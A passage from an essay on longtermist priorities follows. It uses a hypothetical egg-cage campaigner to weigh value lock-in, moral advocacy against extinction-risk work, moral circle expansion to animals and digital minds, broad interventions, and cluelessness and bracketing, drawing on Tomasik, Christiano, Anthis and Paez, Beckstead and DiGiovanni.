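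Rawls's thought experiment supports the same conclusion. People who did not know which generation they belonged to, or what they valued, would probably not let one generation fix the values of all the others. They would have little chance of belonging to that generation, and could easily end up living by values they would have rejected if they had been free to think about them.

The objection is harder to apply to digital minds, since their designers have to give them some motives. A designer could give a mind some concern for others and the ability to question it. Lewis might still dislike the designer's power, but she would be closer to his grown bird, which teaches young birds to fly, than to his poultry-keeper, who raises them for purposes they know nothing about.

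### Leaving no fingerprints

Nate Soares applies a similar concern to the people who may build the first very powerful AI systems. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), he argues that they should use their power to prevent a catastrophe, then hand decisions about the long term to some process that allows for moral growth. He wants the future to be great "on its own terms", without present-day humanity, or any part of it, making its moral opinions permanent. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals two thousand years ago.

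One commenter asked what "on its own terms" could mean, since a future cannot care about anything. He argued that no procedure for letting values change is neutral, because someone has to use present values to decide whose opinions it counts, how they may change and which changes are improvements. He did not think this was a reason to give up, but he thought we should admit that even a good procedure will reflect its makers' values. Another commenter defended Soares by predicting that people will largely come to agree about questions like whether slavery is wrong, and that those who disagree about matters of taste can live differently.

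The critic is right that no procedure is neutral, but procedures differ in how much they leave for later people to decide. The US Constitution allowed later generations to amend nearly all of it, with two main exceptions. No amendment could ban the import of slaves before 1808, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Both exceptions protected political bargains of the time, and the first allowed a great wrong to continue.

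This is a good argument for letting later people revise most of what we decide. It is less reassuring to the egg campaigner if she has helped pass a law against making any mind suffer to save money. Letting later voters repeal the law respects their right to govern themselves, but the minds who would suffer may not have a vote.

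## Choosing what to work on now

Suppose the egg campaigner inherits a million dollars and wants to do as much good as she can. She could spend it on getting more hens out of cages, persuading people that suffering matters in any mind, or helping to prevent a pandemic that might kill everyone. If she cares most about the far future, her choice depends partly on how much of what people value today will last until then.

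### Survival or values

In a 2013 essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares preventing extinction with winning supporters for a value. His example is the wish of some utilitarians to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find the idea pointless or even horrible.

Let *P* be the chance that humanity survives and settles space, *N* the number of people competing to decide what happens then, and *U* the number of them who want utilitronium. The supporters think an empty universe would be worth 0 and one full of utilitronium would be worth 1. Let *E* be what they think a universe shaped by everyone else would be worth. Tomasik assumes that supporters will control a share of the future equal to their share of the people, *U*/*N*. By their standards, the expected value of the future is then

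*P* × [*U*/*N* + (1 − *U*/*N*)*E*].

Since *U*/*N* is tiny, this is almost the same as *P*(*U*/*N* + *E*). If a donor raises the chance of survival by *X* percent of its present level, the value of the future also rises by *X* percent, so she gains

*X* · *P* · (*U*/*N* + *E*).

If she instead raises the number of supporters by *Y* percent, only the supporters' part of the future grows, and she gains about

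*Y* · *P* · (*U*/*N*).

Both expressions contain *P*, so the chance of survival doesn't affect the comparison. Winning supporters is better when *Y*/*X* is greater than 1 + *E*/(*U*/*N*). Tomasik tries a *U*/*N* of 0.00001 and an *E* of 0.0001, which means *Y*/*X* must be greater than 11.

He thinks advocates could easily beat that. Almost everyone already wants to prevent extinction, and it is hard to do. He guesses that an organisation spending millions of dollars on it would be lucky to achieve an *X* of 0.1 percent, while a similar advocacy organisation might achieve a *Y* of 1, 5 or 10 percent. If 500 million people were competing to shape the future, only 5,000 would want utilitronium, so 50 converts would raise support by 1 percent. With so few supporters, he thinks *Y*/*X* might be 1,000 or more.

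In a footnote, Tomasik adds that *U*/*N* is really the share of supporters in the far future, and that a gain made now might be lost again. We can include this by multiplying the second expression by the pass-through, *q*:

*Y* · *P* · *q* · (*U*/*N*).

Advocacy then wins only if *Y*/*X* is greater than 11/*q*. Tomasik's guess of 1,000 for this ratio is well above the 110 needed if a tenth of the change survives, but far below the 11,000 needed if only a thousandth does. With his guess, the two options are equal when *q* is 1.1 percent. Nobody knows whether the true *q* is higher or lower, although it could be high for advocates who reach the right people shortly before a lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a lock-in possible this century.

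A ratio of 1,000 also looks too high. If *X* is 0.1 percent, *Y* has to be 100 percent, so the advocates would have to double the number of supporters. Tomasik's range for an organisation only goes up to 10 percent, which gives a ratio of 100, and *q* would then have to be more than 11 percent.

The egg campaigner's concern for suffering is much more common than a wish for utilitronium. Suppose 10 percent of people will share it, and a future without it would be half as good as one shaped by it. These shares are too large for the approximations above, so the full formula is needed. Each percent added to survival is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 units, and each percent added to support is worth 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05 units, both multiplied by *P*. By coincidence, the threshold is again 11/*q*. But she would now have to persuade 500,000 people instead of 50 to raise support by 1 percent. Tomasik's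 argument is therefore much weaker for values that many people already hold than for rare ones.

The answer also depends on whether a future without the value would be better than extinction. If most minds in that future would be in pain, the campaigner might set *E* at −0.2. Each percent added to survival would then be worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or −0.08, so by her standards preventing extinction would do harm. Tomasik has mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because he thinks settling space might cause astronomical amounts of suffering. But the campaigner should be very wary of this calculation, because a modest change to a guess that nobody can check is enough to make saving humanity count as a harm.

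Forethought's *Better Futures* series similarly compares survival and values, treating the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. On its figures, adding one percentage point to the second number is worth eight times as much as adding one point to the first. This would be true, for example, if the chance of survival were 80 percent and the future were expected to reach 10 percent of the best possible value. But improving either number by 1 percent of its present level would be worth the same. The factor of eight reflects the greater room to improve the second number, and is not evidence that anyone knows how to improve it.

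### Should people compete over values at all?

Christiano thinks the pass-through is low. He guessed that persuading an additional 10 percent of the world to share his values would make the future less than 1 percent better through its effect on far-future values. If so, *q* is probably below about 0.1. Tomasik's argument could still hold, since with a *q* of 0.1 the ratio only has to exceed 110.

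But Christiano's main objection in *Against moral advocacy* was that success would not be particularly desirable anyway. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) attribute two reasons to him: people's values change when they reflect, and a contest between values may be zero-sum.

Suppose two equally large groups expect to share a future worth 100 units. One wants to fill it with happy minds and the other with works of art. Each can afford either to make extinction less likely, which raises the total by 1 unit, or to campaign for its own value. If both work on survival, the total is 102 and each gets 51. If only one campaigns, it gets 60 percent of 101 units, or 60.6, and the other gets 40.4. If both campaign, their efforts cancel out and each gets 50.

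Each group does better by campaigning, whatever the other group does, but if both campaign, both end up with less than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the selfish choice is called "defection".

Tomasik had considered this problem in his essay. He thought that if one person stopped working on extinction, many people with other values would rarely do the same as a result. Even if nine friends followed her, the work lost would be only ten times her own contribution, and advocacy might still be worth more than that. But Christiano's post, published two months later, eventually changed his mind. Tomasik now writes in a note at the top of the essay that he disagrees with it in so far as it encourages defection in dilemmas like this one. He still welcomes advocacy that uses arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they care about, but objects to advocacy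 that only promotes one side.

Six weeks after Christiano's post, Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that groups competing for power may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything. He recommended promoting tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance, and building stronger institutions for compromise. In the example, the two groups could agree to spend all their money on survival and divide the future equally. Each would have to trust the other not to campaign secretly, and groups that do not exist yet could not take part in the agreement.

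Baumann doubts that advocacy is usually zero-sum. He points out that values are hardly ever exact opposites, since nobody wants to make total welfare as low as possible. Most people who disagree with a campaign to widen the moral circle would not be harmed by its success. He also thinks even one-sided advocacy lets people choose from a wider range of values. People already handle political disagreements by promoting their own priorities and then compromising in parliament, a process he considers imperfect but fairly robust.

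This answers only part of the objection. Happiness and art are not opposites either, but the two groups still compete for the same stars. How much a campaign's opponents lose depends on what the campaigners want. Someone who wants the universe filled with utilitronium has to take it from everybody else. The egg campaigner mostly wants other people to avoid causing pain while they pursue their own aims, and if they can do so easily, they lose little when she succeeds. If Forethought is right that people with different values could trade, she might even be able to offer them something in return. So Christiano's objection is stronger against the value in Tomasik's example than against the egg campaigner's.

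### How much advocacy takes for granted

Someone who works on the dangers of advanced AI has to assume that AI will be a pivotal technology, and usually needs a fairly detailed idea of what could go wrong. Baumann thinks advocacy depends on fewer predictions. If more people care about suffering, they can respond to whatever happens, including events that nobody today has imagined.

He admits that this still assumes three things. The first is that advocacy increases the number of people who hold the value, rather than provoking a backlash that reduces it. The second is that people with better values act better, which is not certain. For example, many supporters of animal rights want to preserve wilderness, although wild animals may suffer a great deal there. The third is that human values will have some influence on the future, which they might not if competition or an uncontrolled AI decides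 everything.

All three have to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true would be about 51 percent. That is fairly good for a claim about the far future, but not obviously better than the odds for a more specific plan.

Baumann's most useful point is that advocacy can affect the far future without directly changing its values. Suppose the campaigner persuades a student, who later helps to write the first law on digital minds. Public opinion might return to where it started within a generation, but the law might last. The calculation above leaves this out because *q* measures only how much of the change in values survives. Baumann adds that the change in values need not shrink over time, since new supporters can recruit others.

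It could also shrink very fast. He mentions the Westboro Baptist Church, an American group known for picketing funerals with anti-gay signs, which may have produced more gay-rights activists than opponents. He expects compassionate causes to provoke less opposition, because people who disagree with them seldom want the opposite. That seems right while a cause is small, but people who would lose money if it succeeded might organise against it once success looked possible.

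One doubt that is harder to answer is that the persuader may have the wrong values. Someone who has thought about morality more carefully than 99.9 percent of people still has about eight million equals, and many of them disagree with her. She has more reason to give people arguments they can evaluate for themselves than to rely on slogans, because the arguments may do some good even if she is mistaken.

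Hardly anyone measures whether advocacy changes values. Campaigners can count the supermarkets that stop selling caged eggs, and researchers can try to find out whether people buy fewer eggs, though even this is difficult. Neither measure shows whether people care more about animals, let alone whether they would apply that concern to a digital mind.

People's beliefs about animals are a poor guide to what they buy. Anthis and Paez report that about 87 percent of American adults think farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as much as humans do. Yet by their figures, about 99 percent of farmed animals in the United States live on factory farms, and the share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at around 5 or 6 percent since 1999. So a campaign could convince almost everyone that hens suffer without changing much about how hens live.

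Baumann is mildly optimistic about advocacy but unsure whether it does more good than trying to shape new technologies directly. He suggests combining them by trying to influence the values of the people who build the technology. Advocates would then have fewer people to persuade, since only a few thousand may have much say in how the first digital minds are made, whereas persuading 500,000 members of the public is expensive. However, this approach would make cooperation harder, because every other group would have the same reason to lobby those few thousand people.

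### The present cause

If the campaigner spends her million dollars campaigning against cages, she can negotiate privately with a supermarket chain. She might threaten to publish photographs of its suppliers' farms, and the chain might agree to stop selling eggs from caged hens. Millions of hens could benefit, but most shoppers would never hear about the agreement, so it would probably change few people's values.

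A referendum would be slower but might persuade more people. In 2008, about 63 percent of Californians who voted on a ballot measure to ban very tight confinement of hens, calves and pregnant pigs supported it. The measure led to a public argument about what people owe to animals. Some voters may have thought about this for the first time, though others probably supported the ban just because it sounded kind and required nothing of them right away.

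Either campaign could also weaken concern for animals. A shopper who once felt uneasy about eggs may think the problem has been solved when the box says "cage-free", although hens in crowded barns can still injure one another by pecking. The campaign would then have helped hens but made her less likely to support further changes. Or the label might get her used to paying for a hen's comfort. Both outcomes are plausible, and researchers would have to follow shoppers for years to find out which is more common.

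### The value behind it

Jacy Anthis, who also wrote *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, and the philosopher Eze Paez argue that people who want to prevent enormous future suffering should prioritize expanding the moral circle, ideally to include every sentient being. They define this expansion as a community giving more consideration to a number of beings that it used to give less than full consideration.

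The definition doesn't require the change to be an improvement, so people can agree that a circle has expanded but disagree about whether it should have. It also counts only gains, so a society that began to consider 200 individuals and stopped considering 1,000 others would still have expanded its circle. Anthis and Paez note that one could define a net version by subtracting the losses.

Their strategy works only if one expansion of the moral circle makes the next more likely. For example, the abolition of slavery would need to have made people somewhat more willing to consider the interests of women, animals or digital minds. As evidence, Anthis and Paez point out that prominent opponents of slavery also founded some of the first societies for protecting animals. William Wilberforce helped found the one that became Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals, and George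 Thorndike Angell founded a similar society in Massachusetts.

This shows that some people cared about both causes, but not that winning the first led others to support the second. Wilberforce might have worked to protect animals even if the campaign against the slave trade had failed. Anthis and Paez recognise that something else, such as growing wealth, could have caused both changes. In the century after Angell founded his society, farmers began keeping hens in battery cages. If concern for slaves did carry over to animals, it carried over to horses and dogs much sooner than to hens.

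The campaigner could spend her money this way by teaching people to ask who can suffer before they ask who is human. She might use hens as an example, but would also discuss fish, insects and digital minds. This fits the restated concern, "do not make a being suffer to save a little money", better than a campaign about cages does, and it is more likely to be useful in a world without hens. But it will help fewer hens next year. The campaigner would also have much more trouble telling whether she was succeeding, because she would have nothing like a supermarket's signed agreement about cages to show that people had widened their moral circle.

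She could also push people to expand the moral circle too far, a risk that Anthis and Paez discuss. If people wrongly came to believe that every chatbot suffers, they might spend large sums protecting software that feels nothing and leave hens in cages. Teaching people how to find out which beings can suffer seems safer than teaching them a list of those beings.

### General capacity

Some people would avoid betting on any particular cause or value. Beckstead argued in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) that what matters most is doing what is best, in expectation, for the general path along which our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. He distinguished broad attempts to improve that path from targeted ones. Broad attempts "focus on unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects" (quoted in EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*),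 while targeted ones aim at more specific effects or a narrower range of them.

Beckstead's (2013) talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* distinguishes targeted attempts, which prepare for specific, pivotal challenges that people expect humanity to face, from broad ones, which improve humanity's ability to deal with many possible challenges. Drafting a treaty on digital minds would be targeted, while improving schools, making courts more honest or helping governments admit mistakes would be broad.

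A broad effort usually needs many steps to affect the far future, but it can do so by many paths. If a path has five steps, each with a 70 percent chance of working, the whole path works about 17 percent of the time. With ten such paths, the chance that at least one works is about 84 percent if they succeed or fail independently. In practice they would often fail together, for instance in a major war, and some might lead to harm.

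Supporters of broad efforts often appeal to history, as the EA Forum notes. In 1800, no one could have drawn up a useful plan for controlling nuclear weapons, but someone who supported science, education or peace between nations could have helped later people deal with problems she could not have imagined. J. J. C. Smart also appealed to history, decades before Beckstead, using Jeremy Bentham and Karl Marx as his examples.

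She could also have helped later people do things she would have hated. In the 1920s, researchers trying to prevent rickets in children discovered vitamin D. Farmers then added it to chicken feed, so hens no longer needed sunlight to stay healthy. This made it much easier to keep them indoors all year, and eventually in cages. Most people would say the discovery was good overall, since rickets crippled many children. But someone who gave as much weight to a hen's suffering as to a child's might not agree.

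The value of general capacity, like that of the resources we leave to later people, depends on the aims of those who use it. People often defend efforts to keep humanity's options open by saying that wiser successors can then decide what to do. This assumes that wiser successors will exist and that whoever has the power to decide will listen to them.

Still, this policy has an advantage over the other two if she is unsure of her own values. People who disagree about hens can agree that governments should be able to correct their mistakes, so she would be cooperating with most of her opponents. She could also fund the kinds of capacity most likely to help the powerless, such as research into how to tell whether a being suffers, or legal work on how a court could hear a complaint from someone who cannot speak. This work would help hens now and digital minds later, even if the cage disappeared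 and her campaign were forgotten.

### Not knowing whether we help or harm

All three policies have long-run effects that nobody can foresee. The campaigner can ignore some of them. If she delays a shopper for ten seconds with a leaflet, he may meet a different person on the way home and have different children, whose descendants may include a tyrant or a great doctor. But she has no more reason to expect either one if she gives him the leaflet than if she doesn't, so the possibilities cancel out.

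The choice is hard when she has reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Cage-free eggs may teach people to care about animals, or make them more comfortable with using animals. Higher egg prices may lead people to switch to beans, or to chicken. She has no good argument that such reasons balance exactly, and any number she gives for the balance will be partly arbitrary.

Suppose the campaign is certain to benefit a million hens by one unit each. It will also make the lives of future digital minds either better or worse by a trillion units in total. She can't settle on a probability that it will make them better, and thinks any figure from 40 to 60 percent would be reasonable. At 60 percent, the expected effect on future minds is +200 billion units. At 40 percent, it is −200 billion. The million units for the hens don't change the sign in either case, and two million wouldn't either,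 so she can't say whether she should run the campaign.

A recent version of this objection concerns outcomes we have not thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that we cannot conceive of many of the futures that matter, and that we cannot trust our intuitions to allow for what we have missed. He concludes that a person who wants to benefit everyone impartially, over the whole future, cannot say that one strategy is better than another. A rich Christian in 1200 who wanted to help the distant future might have paid for a crusade. Even with very careful estimates, he might never have considered the value of experimental science, because he had no idea it could exist.

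This counts against work on survival and general capacity as much as against advocacy. Promoting peace and free inquiry looks like a good choice for someone living in 1800, but we can judge only by what has happened so far. If humanity goes on to fill the galaxy with minds in pain, that choice may have helped cause the worst thing that ever happened.

DiGiovanni's conclusion may be too strong. People often have to act on poor evidence, and a person who refuses to guess still ends up doing something. A common reply is that people who act on their best guesses will do better than people who treat the options as incomparable. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) complained that both sides had been exchanging intuitions, and wrote a computer simulation to compare the two kinds of agent. Simulations can make the disagreement more precise, but an agent's success in one depends on the rules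 the programmer chose. One such rule is whether the agent learns how its choices turned out, and people alive today won't learn how theirs affected the far future.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton et al., 2025), which DiGiovanni co-wrote, is an attempt to formalise a common-sense response. It proposes that people "bracket", or set aside, the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. On this view, the campaigner in the example should set aside the effects on digital minds and run the campaign, because it certainly benefits the hens.

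The paper offers two ways of bracketing. In bottom-up bracketing, a person choosing between options considers each possible beneficiary separately, sets aside those for whom she can't tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. In top-down bracketing, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which she can tell which option is better for the group as a whole.

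Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can lead to different choices. Suppose a medicine will give one of two hens two more good years and take one year from the other, and a vet has no idea which hen will benefit. For each hen separately, he can't say whether the medicine is better than no treatment. Bottom-up bracketing therefore sets both hens aside and gives him no reason to use it, although the two together will certainly gain a year. Top-down bracketing considers them together and favours the medicine. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that the bottom-up version can conflict in this way with the principle of preferring an option that is better however things turn out.

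Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A person with such rankings might pay a little for each exchange and end up with her original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues reply that a natural extension of the theory to a series of choices avoids this loss. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) recalls that DiGiovanni had earlier been sympathetic to this type of response but raised doubts about it.

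Bracketing is hard to accept mainly because it lets a million units decide a question in which trillions may be at stake. A longtermist could object that the campaigner has shown only that she doesn't know what to do about the trillions, not that they don't matter. That is true, but she has to choose something, and a benefit she can predict seems a better reason than a guess that could as easily have gone the other way. Kollin and colleagues conclude that in practice their theory favours helping beings in the near future over trying to shape the distant future.

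### Helping hens for their own sake

The campaigner can think her campaign is worthwhile without relying on bracketing or any other theory about the far future. Someone who pulls a child out of a pond doesn't first ask whether the rescue will improve the far future. If a million dollars gives a million hens room to spread their wings for a year, the cost is one dollar per hen. Whether that is a good use of the money depends on facts about hens, farms and prices that people can check. They can visit the barns, count injuries and find out whether the farmers kept their promises.

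This defence shows that the campaign does some good, but not that it does the most good. A longtermist who thought she could reliably make extinction less likely would still prefer to do that. The defence also doesn't justify the campaigner in making claims about the far future when she asks for donations. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the fastest way to help hens were also the best way to protect digital minds in a thousand years, so a donor should ask for evidence.

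To find out whether a campaign against hen cages also changes how people think about other beings, she could pay researchers to run a survey before a referendum on cages. They could ask a few thousand people in that state, and in a similar state without a referendum, what they think about hens, fish and digital minds, then ask the same people again five and ten years later. If the voters who had argued about cages were no more concerned about fish or digital minds than people elsewhere, the campaign's effect probably didn't extend beyond hens, and she should judge it by what it did for them.
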